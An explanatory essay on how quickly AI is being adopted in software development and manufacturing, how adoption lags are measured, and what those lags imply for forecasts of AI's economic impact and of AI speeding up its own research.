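# How fast AI is being adopted in coding and manufacturing, and what adoption lags mean for AI timelines

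## What an adoption lag is and how it is measured

AI has spread through software development far faster than through factories. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that in one large set of open-source projects, AI agents made 1.6% of commits (recorded code changes) in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026, not counting routine bots. US manufacturers are among the slower adopters. Using a Census Bureau survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that production is one of the business functions where firms are least likely to use AI, well behind sales and marketing.

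An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming able to do a task and people widely using it for that task. Economists have measured such lags for steamships, tractors and the internet. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, or speed up its own development, rest on assumptions about how quickly people will put its new abilities to use. Whether AI adoption has been slow depends a good deal on what one counts. Estimates of the AI adoption rate among US firms in late 2025 run from under 20% to nearly 80%.

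### From invention to diffusion

Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to start using a technology. Diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in work and organisation that make it useful. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, treat diffusion as the combined result of individual adoption decisions over time.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan splits the path from invention to diffusion into four stages, each measured differently. The first is methods and capabilities, such as a large language model that can write code, which researchers measure with benchmarks. In the second, a company builds a product around the model, such as a code editor, and researchers run uplift studies to compare people's work with and without it. The third is early adoption,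 when individuals start making simple apps with the product, and researchers use surveys to count them. The fourth is adaptation, when organisations, business models and sometimes laws change to suit the technology, and the results appear in economic indicators.

A model can have a capability and still be far from a useful product. Narayanan's example is the bar exam, which language models can pass, though lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The length of an adoption lag therefore depends on where the measurement starts. Measuring from the first impressive benchmark score counts years of product development as slow adoption, so it gives a longer lag than measuring from the first reliable product.

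The measured lag depends just as much on the end point chosen. Comin and Mestieri end the lag when a country begins to use a technology. By that definition, the average lag across 25 technologies was 44 years, ranging from 7 for the internet to 121 for steam and motor ships. A country can reach that point while almost nobody there uses the technology. They also describe a "usage lag", which compares levels of use between countries. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, so its usage lag was 13 years.

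AI complicates the measurement of adoption lags because the technology keeps changing under the same name. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that almost a year after "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. By contrast, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. Chatbot users at large and developers who pay for each request are different populations, so a lag measured in one is a poor guide to the other.

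### Breadth, intensity and effect

Most headline adoption rates measure breadth, meaning how many people or firms use a tool at all. Intensity is how much of their work they do with it, and effect is how their output changes as a result. People often quote a figure for one of these as if it measured another.

Comin and Mestieri note that the usual statistics count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They illustrate the problem with payment cards. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of transactions per cardholder, so one country can have many times more card transactions per person than another with the same share of cardholders.

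The same problem arises with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with limited supervision. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) check whether a project shows any trace of an agent and separately measure the proportion of its commits that had AI help. In their earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), roughly a quarter of projects showed some trace, but in that figure a project with AI help in a twentieth of its commits counts the same as one with AI help in most of them.

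Many US workers use AI, but far fewer use it intensively. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), estimates that about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 12% used it daily. Narayanan gives a similar overall rate, 40% of adults, along with an estimate that AI use takes up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each productivity figure is exactly a quarter of the matching hours figure, so the gain appears to be calculated by assuming that an hour of work with AI yields 25% more than an hour without it, rather than observed as a rise in output. Observing the effect directly is much harder, because time saved on one task may not affect a firm's final product.

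### Counting firms and counting workers

A hypothetical town has ten firms and 1,000 workers. Nine firms employ 10 people each, and the tenth employs 910. The big firm and one of the small ones use AI. The users are 90 of the big firm's workers and all 10 of the small firm's. Each of these 100 workers spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week working with AI and gets 25% more done in those hours.

| What one counts | Working | Result |
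|---|---|---|
| Firms, all counted equally | 2 of 10 firms | 20% |
| Firms, weighted by employees | 920 of 1,000 workers | 92% |
| Workers who use AI | 100 of 1,000 workers | 10% |
| Hours of work done with AI | 400 of 40,000 hours | 1% |
| Rise in total output, if all hours are otherwise equally productive | 25% of 1% | 0.25% |

Every line is correct. The 92% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, so at most 92% of workers could have access to it at work.

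The US economy is nearly as lopsided as the town. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. The largest firms also adopt AI the most. The Census Bureau, which counts firms equally, estimated AI adoption at about 18% at the end of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which weights firms by number of employees, estimated it at 78% in November.

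Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting explain a considerable share of that gap, but they probably explain less than one might suppose. The full working paper behind Bonney and colleagues' summary, also called *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), applies both weightings to the same Census answers and gets 18% and 32%, so weighting by employees closes only 14 of the 60 points. Allen's other explanations must therefore account for more of the gap. Businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever fills in the Census form, and executives may feel some pressure to report that they use it. Only about 10% of businesses answered the Census supplement, which leaves room for error in the Census figures as well.

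### The S-shaped curve

Plotted over time, breadth often traces a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted curves of this shape to the spread of hybrid seed across US states and described each by its origin, slope and ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, and exp is the exponential function. The midpoint, t0, is when half have adopted and the share is rising fastest. The constant k sets the speed of adoption. While s is small, it grows at a rate of about k per year, so it doubles roughly every 0.69/k years.

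The formula also gives the time from 10% to 90%. At 10%, the bottom of the fraction must equal 10, so exp(−k(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/k. At 90%, the exponential equals 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/k. The difference is 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.4/k. If k is 0.5 per year, going from 10% to 90% takes almost nine years. A tool whose share doubles every year while it is still rare would take a little over six years, longer than its early growth might suggest.

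Under this formula, everyone eventually adopts. A more general version replaces the 1 in the numerator with a ceiling, L. Early data provide very little information about L. Long before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is close to L·exp(−k·t0)·exp(kt). L and t0 then appear only in the combination L·exp(−k·t0), so a low ceiling with an early midpoint produces almost the same early values as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

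Suppose two tools each have 1% of their potential users today and k is 1 per year for both, but adoption will level off at 20% for the first and 100% for the second. A year ago, adoption was 0.38% for the first and 0.37% for the second. A year from now, it will be 2.5% and 2.7%, a difference much smaller than ordinary survey error. In five years, it will be 18% and 60%.

In an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) tested how well fitted S-curves recover a known ceiling from simulated data. With 5% of the curve visible, a fitting method matched to the data gave a median estimate of about 40% of the true ceiling. A more common method gave a median of about 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The downward bias lasted until 30 to 40% of the curve was visible. An S-curve fitted to the first few years of AI adoption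 will therefore tend to underestimate eventual use, with a very wide margin of error.

The logistic curve also fits measures of breadth better than measures of intensity. Comin and Mestieri describe a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs, using measures that include intensity, such as cars per head. The curve fitted badly in 53% of them, often because the ceiling kept rising. The amount of code a developer produces with AI has no fixed ceiling, unlike the share of firms using AI, which cannot exceed 100%.

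### Missed forecasts

Nobody can say a forecast was missed unless it specifies a date, a population and a measure. The claim that AI will write 90% of code by the end of next year has a date, but it could refer to code inside one AI company, public code on GitHub or all the code in commercial use. Even the careful study by Robbes and colleagues covers only part of the field, because its sample came from projects with at least 10 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The claim also doesn't specify a measure. Lines of code, commits and merged pull requests (sets of changes that someone has reviewed and accepted) could all give different answers.

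The way adoption is measured can also change partway through a series. The Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". On November 17, 2025, it revised its core AI questions to cover any business function (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). The reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points from the old series to the new one, which Allen calculates as a 159% increase. Few factories can have changed that much in so short a time, so a forecast about AI in manufacturing could have become correct only because the wording changed.

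An adoption lag is the delay between when a technology can do a job and when it is used for that job. A forecast miss is the gap between a projection and an outcome, and either can occur without the other. If a robot maker projects 10,000 machines at work by a certain date and delivers 500, it has missed its forecast. But if the machines cannot yet do the job, there is no adoption lag, because the lag begins only once they can.

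Adoption can also lag when forecasts are accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Yet about nine in ten businesses were still not using a technology that had been on general sale for more than two years. Late in 2025, firms expected the rate to pass 20% in the first half of 2026. Bonney and colleagues estimated it at about 18% in April, with two months of that period left.

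### Which timeline a lag could move

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular ability or have a particular effect on the world. An adoption lag affects these dates in different ways, though people often talk about "AI timelines" as if there were only one date.

The date at which AI can do most coding depends on its abilities, so slow adoption does not by itself delay that date, but it might do so indirectly. Narayanan argues that AI has largely used up what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, slow adoption would also slow the growth of AI's abilities.

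Automating AI research requires more than automating coding, since researchers also choose questions, design experiments and judge the results. Adoption inside a few AI companies matters most directly for this timeline. Those companies could be using AI for most of their work while the typical factory uses none.

The date of transformative impact, meaning a change in economic output or the pace of science comparable to the industrial revolution, is the date AI gains the necessary ability plus the time that ability takes to spread. This lag need not be fixed, as more capable systems may be easier to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they say that a disappointing model release should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view. As an example of how ability and impact can diverge, they cite a 2021 essay about what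 2026 would look like by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They judge that he got the technology strikingly right and the direction of its social effects mostly wrong. Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects, but one forecaster's record is weak evidence for a general rule.

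## The case that slow adoption will spread AI's effects over decades

The fuller case for gradual effects rests on economic history and on how hard it is to put a new technology to work. Narayanan and Kapoor made it in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that an AI model changes nothing until people use it, and that several slow steps lie between the model and its effects, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen.

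*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of this thesis as almost tautological, and most of it is. Hardly anyone denies that someone has to deploy AI before it can help or harm. But the claim that its effects will take decades to spread is separate and empirical. A person could accept every step in the causal chain and still expect the whole process to take five years. The case therefore depends on how strict the speed limits on adoption are, and on whether AI itself can loosen them.

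### Speed limits from product to workplace

Turning a model into a dependable product often requires practice in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improve in a loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up each round compared with the one before.

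Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers cost money, even though few office jobs are as dangerous as driving. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, separately in each firm, and privacy concerns limit how much firms will share. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes another obstacle, the cost of fitting a general system to a specialised task. A firm will pay for that customisation only if it has enough of the work to justify the cost, so a small firm with an unusual task may hold off long after the underlying model is good enough.

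Then people have to change how they work. Individuals learn a tool's weaknesses fairly slowly but predictably. Changes that need collective agreement are harder to forecast. The *guide* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the clear drawbacks of not modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up a part of the workflow that wasn't the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. In legal services, they expect some of the gain to be lost to an arms race between the parties.

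They expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are most serious. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression with a few hand-picked variables. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic illustrates one reason for such caution. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to anticipate.

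This evidence comes from institutions buying specialised software, but people can start using a chatbot without any institution's approval. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, raises this objection. The group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is that it expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, but it also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The *guide* answers similar claims with an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in the survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, and neither shows how often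 the chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Which adopters matter depends on the effect. National productivity is an average, so a few bold firms cannot raise it much until they grow large or others copy them. But a single bold firm might be enough to produce a scientific breakthrough or cause a serious accident.

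Part of the forecast is also a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that society "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses, and they don't want it to allow rapid experiments on people for the sake of AI development. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but sceptical reading, summarises the essay as a prediction that no fast path exists to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice that people will make to keep humans in charge and remain cautious. A government or company that chose otherwise could shorten the lag, at some risk, without disproving that past technologies spread slowly.

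### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

In the best-known historical example, the economist Paul David compared the computer with the electric dynamo in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of David's work, electricity's effects did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after that. David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and that the share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

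In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so owners had to place machines near the shafts. Many early electric factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes took years of experiment across many industries. Owners also had to hire and train workers differently, because workers in the new plants had more autonomy.

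Factory owners also delayed switching to electricity because they had little reason to scrap buildings that still worked. David found that the fastest-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, tended to switch first. Software companies have old code and old habits but no shafts and belts to wear out, so the electricity example should be a better guide to robots in factories than to coding agents.

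### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. While a firm is learning to use a new technology, it invests money and labour in redesigning processes and training staff. Statisticians mostly don't count the results of this investment as output, though they would count a new machine.

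Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. For three years it assigns 4 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to 96, and measured productivity drops by 4%. In the fourth year the 4 return to their old jobs, and the redesigned firm produces 106. The firm gave up 12 units of output during the redesign and now produces 6 extra units a year, so it recovers the loss in two years. If statisticians had counted the redesign as an asset worth the 12 units given up, measured output would have stayed at 100 during the first three years, and measured productivity would not have dropped.

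So the dip is partly an artefact of measurement, but the delay is real, because customers get no extra goods until the fourth year. The J-curve also makes early evidence hard to interpret, since a technology that will never raise productivity can produce the same flat or falling figures as one that is about to raise it substantially.

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used data on many industries to estimate how long computers and communications equipment took to raise productivity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The technology was a modest drag on productivity for the first four years, and the gains became statistically significant only after eight. They peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. In the national figures, the productivity boom arrived about 15 years after the personal computer went on sale in 1981.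 Lichtenberg calculates that if ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's, AI's first clear gains would come in about 2030 and the peak in about 2034.

Those dates may be too early. Twelve years after 1981 is 1993, before the national boom began, so Peng's analysis probably counts years from when each industry began investing rather than from the launch of the PC. If so, an industry that started spending heavily on AI in 2025 would see its first clear gain in about 2033 and its peak in 2037. The estimate of eight years to the first clear gain also depends partly on statistical power, because the analysis could have missed a small gain that began earlier.

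Lichtenberg lists three causes of the delay with computers, and two of them are less serious for chatbots, which would make AI's lag shorter. Computer components stayed expensive through the 1980s, and many uses, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people had joined. A chatbot costs little to try and is useful to its first user. The third and largest cause was reorganisation. Goldman estimates that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and organisational change, and spending on reorganisation did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, and they were not always the earliest adopters.

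Goldman finds that investment in AI hardware is rising faster than hardware investment did at the same stage of the computer boom, while investment in reorganisation is rising more slowly than in the 1990s. Official statistics may be missing some of the spending on reorganisation. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026. Lichtenberg adds that workers' resistance could delay the gains further. His evidence includes a survey in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, but an AI firm helped run it and, as he notes, has a commercial interest in the subject.

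Even so, these dates are hard to reconcile with a lag of several decades. In January 2026, a contributor quoted by the World Economic Forum (2026) expected most of the productivity gains within three to five years, if firms had the skills and changed how they were organised. That means 2029 to 2031, less than a decade before the peak in 2034 or 2037 on the computer's schedule.

The size of the gain matters as well as its timing. If the 0.6 points refer to annual productivity growth, as seems likely, ten years at the peak rate would leave output about 6% higher than it would otherwise be. That would matter a great deal for government budgets, but it is far smaller than the gains from an industrial revolution. The computer's J-curve is therefore evidence about how long firms take to benefit from a useful tool, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do most jobs.

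### Faster than the personal computer?

The strongest evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 40% of working-age US adults used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after its first mass-market product, and the PC had reached about 20% after three years, the earliest point for which they had data. At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. It was ahead in overall use, which includes use at home.

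Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures count users rather than hours of use, and that a PC cost far more than access to a chatbot. They think it "quite possible" that generative AI has spread much more slowly than the PC. The point about hours is fair, but they don't estimate how many hours people spent at PCs in the early 1980s, so they have shown only that the question is open. Their point about cost is weaker. A low price may make the comparison an unfair measure of enthusiasm, but it is also a reason for AI to spread faster, so adoption forecasts should account for it.

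Hours of use are also a flawed measure of intensity, because brief use can matter a lot. AI Futures Project notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. Coding agents make the problem worse, since a developer might spend two minutes describing a change that an agent then spends an hour writing and testing. A survey of the developer's time would record two minutes. As agents take over longer tasks, hours of human use will understate how much work AI does.

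*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects the PC as a comparison. It proposes search engines, social media and smartphones instead, which took off in years rather than decades, and adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' use of AI through their own software. These consumer technologies are better precedents than the PC for how fast people will pick up a chatbot, but they are poor precedents for a quick economic payoff, since US productivity growth slowed during the decade in which smartphones became common.

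### Whether AI can install itself

AI can help with its own adoption, unlike the technologies behind every historical lag, such as the electric motor, which could not redesign a factory. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, read the manuals and train the staff. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, while earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs around them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view among advocates of fast timelines that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after arriving, even though electricity and the internet took decades.

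Some arithmetic shows what this possibility could and could not do. Suppose a lag of T years consists of steps that follow one another. AI can do a share p of them and speeds those up by a factor s. The new lag is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

If AI can do 60% of the work of adoption and does it ten times faster, a 15-year lag like the computer's falls to 6.9 years. Infinitely fast AI would only cut it to 6 years, because the other 40% of the work would take as long as before. If AI can do 90% of the work, still ten times faster, the lag falls to under 3 years. The result depends much more on p, the share of the work AI can do, than on how fast the AI is, and nobody has a good estimate of p.

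Narayanan and Kapoor in effect argue that p is well below one and will stay there. The *guide* says that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside those systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Researchers need time to observe patients in clinical trials, and legislators have to change laws. AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent AI could help overcome even these bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Its evidence is that 51% of government employees in a survey used AI daily or several times a week. This high rate of use does not show that any agency now makes decisions faster.

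The group also disputes the example of self-driving cars. Since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the group argues that the long development loop comes from AI's need for large amounts of data, and it expects that need to shrink. This answers only part of the argument, because even if a system learned quickly, regulators would still want to know how often it crashes, and serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great many miles. Teenagers can get a licence after a short test because society already has a century of experience with human drivers.

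Competition could make reorganisation less necessary, because a new company built around AI could take customers from an old one that refuses to change. Second Thoughts compares this to Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. The fast-growing industries in David's account of electrification are similar. Competing this way is feasible in software, where a new firm needs little capital or permission. It is much harder in hospitals and air traffic control, and a new car factory takes years to build whoever owns it. AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories.

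There is little direct evidence so far that AI is installing itself. The *guide*, from September 2025, describes OpenAI sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and with farmers directly, on uses like advice about pesticides. OpenAI would have little reason to pay engineers to do that if its models could do it alone, but the models have improved a good deal since. Goldman's finding that spending on reorganisation lags behind hardware spending could mean that firms have not started to reorganise, or that AI is making reorganisation cheaper. If AI is making it cheaper, productivity gains should appear much sooner than they did with computers.

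### Whether lags are getting shorter

In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies sooner. Comin and Mestieri later estimated adoption lags that fit the same trend, with the longest for steam and motor ships and the shortest for the internet. If that trend continued, AI's adoption lag would be short.

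Some of that trend may come from the data, which end in 2003. They cannot include a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1980, so the observed lags for recent technologies are bound to be short. More importantly, these lags measure only the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country. Chatbots are largely past that stage, since many countries got ChatGPT within months of its release. The 45-year average is therefore almost no help in estimating how much longer AI's effects will take. In other work, Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in adoption lags but widened in intensity of use.

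Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the *guide* that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Users of the early internet had years to get used to it while prices fell and websites multiplied, whereas people today must decide whether to use a new AI feature on the day it appears. They think this explains why AI feels so much faster than earlier technologies, though most people, most of the time, still decide not to use it. By contrast, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* that society now has more inertia against change than in earlier technological revolutions.

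The delay between a technology's launch and its payoff is more relevant than the dates at which countries began to use it, but there are very few examples. Electricity and computers both have disputed starting dates, and two such cases cannot show whether the delay is getting shorter or longer. Electricity took nearly 40 years to pay off. The PC took about 15, counting from 1981, but that is a late starting point because businesses had used computers since the 1950s. The delay from the first commercial computers to the boom of the late 1990s was around 45 years, longer than for electricity.

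*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI may not be comparable to electricity, because earlier technologies complemented human thought and AI imitates it. On this view, slow adoption by institutions is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. That is right, but a forecast of economic effects needs evidence about institutions. The objection is much stronger against the claim that effects must remain gradual even once AI can do the work without the people in those institutions.

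### What the authors revised in 2026

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view of how fast AI can spread within one occupation. Their original essay said that AI's impact on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. In June 2026 they called adoption there "exceptionally rapid", in an essay reprinted by Machine Learning Times (2026). Their argument is now about the effects of adoption. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses the second part, but that better models alone will not automate the other two. They infer that most other professions, which are more regulated than software, will be better protected from mass layoffs.

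This position is easier to defend than a general claim that people are slow to adopt AI, but it changes which evidence would count against the thesis. Quick adoption would now count only if AI went on to take over the deciding and delivering as well.

The 2025 *guide* said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, would not lead to superintelligence. It mentioned only in a footnote that achieving recursive self-improvement would make its thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan stated this condition more clearly in a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

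In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL, whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit social transformation more than capabilities will. They treat these bottlenecks as problems to work on. For example, if slow clinical trials would hold back AI-discovered drugs, they want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster.

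The exception for recursive self-improvement is large because the first steps towards it would take place inside AI companies. Slow adoption by hospitals, regulators and car factories would not delay those steps.

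## The case that AI companies' own use matters most

The best-known account of AI speeding up its own development is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The speed-up happens entirely inside a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI agents to do AI research and uses each one to help build the next. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models for its own use and releases weaker ones to the public later. By March 2027, its agents match 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. Later agents take over the rest of the research, and superintelligence arrives before the end of the year.

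The argument depends on five claims:

- AI companies put their own models to work heavily and almost at once.
- This makes their researchers more productive, and doesn't just produce more code.
- More productive researchers make AI improve faster, even though experiments also need computing power.
- Each improvement speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find.
- AI built this way could have large effects before most firms had adopted its predecessors.

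The evidence gets thinner down the list.

### How heavily AI companies use their own models

Inside the leading AI companies, the adoption lag for coding agents is close to zero. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview model before the public could, and by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing over 80% of the code it merged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams'. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that individual OpenAI researchers run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day. Allen found that daily users were still a small minority of US workers in late 2025.

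The most quoted figure on what this use produces comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline instead, but that probably makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2025.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and are a poor measure of quality. Engineers now produce code faster than colleagues can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

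There are good reasons to discount such polls. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, ran a trial in which developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) concluded that the results gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

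Epoch AI measured output at OpenAI using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to write each merged pull request, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days included more than 24 hours of such work, which nobody could do unaided. The figure a year earlier was 2%, but that was only two of 101 contributor-days, so the second half of 2025 is a better baseline, at about 1% of 1,000 contributor-days.

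Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The three models' estimates mostly matched on which pull requests were larger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the number of hours. About three quarters of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 still contained less than 12 hours of work.

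### What eight times as much code is worth

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code, since research output does not rise in proportion to code. He was estimating researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output.

He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

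Y = C^β × E^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and E is everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If C rises eightfold and E stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Code has diminishing returns in this formula, so each further doubling of output would take four times as much code.

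It also assumes a particular answer to how well code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that extra code is nearly useless without more of everything else, and a high σ means that code can largely replace it. Cobb-Douglas sets σ at 1. For other values, Kwa uses a more general formula for the uplift, U:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

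Here g is how many times more code a researcher writes in an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but if researchers divide their time sensibly, it must be consistent with the eightfold rise in total code. That gives a second equation, 8 = g^σ / U^(σ−1), which Kwa solves together with the first.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
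|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for the total amount of code to rise eightfold, and that frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so the same rise implies a much smaller speed-up, but each extra line is worth more.

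The two effects nearly cancel only because the rise in code happens to be eightfold. Close to σ = 1, they cancel when the rise is e², or about 7.4. With a 20-fold rise, the uplift would be 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 1. If Anthropic's code output keeps climbing, the results of Kwa's method will depend more and more on σ, the substitution rate, which nobody has measured.

The eightfold rise also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If a researcher spent 20 hours a week on each and AI made coding instant, they could spend all 40 hours on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so their useful code output could at most double. Either code can partly replace other work, as when someone runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code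 that their research doesn't need.

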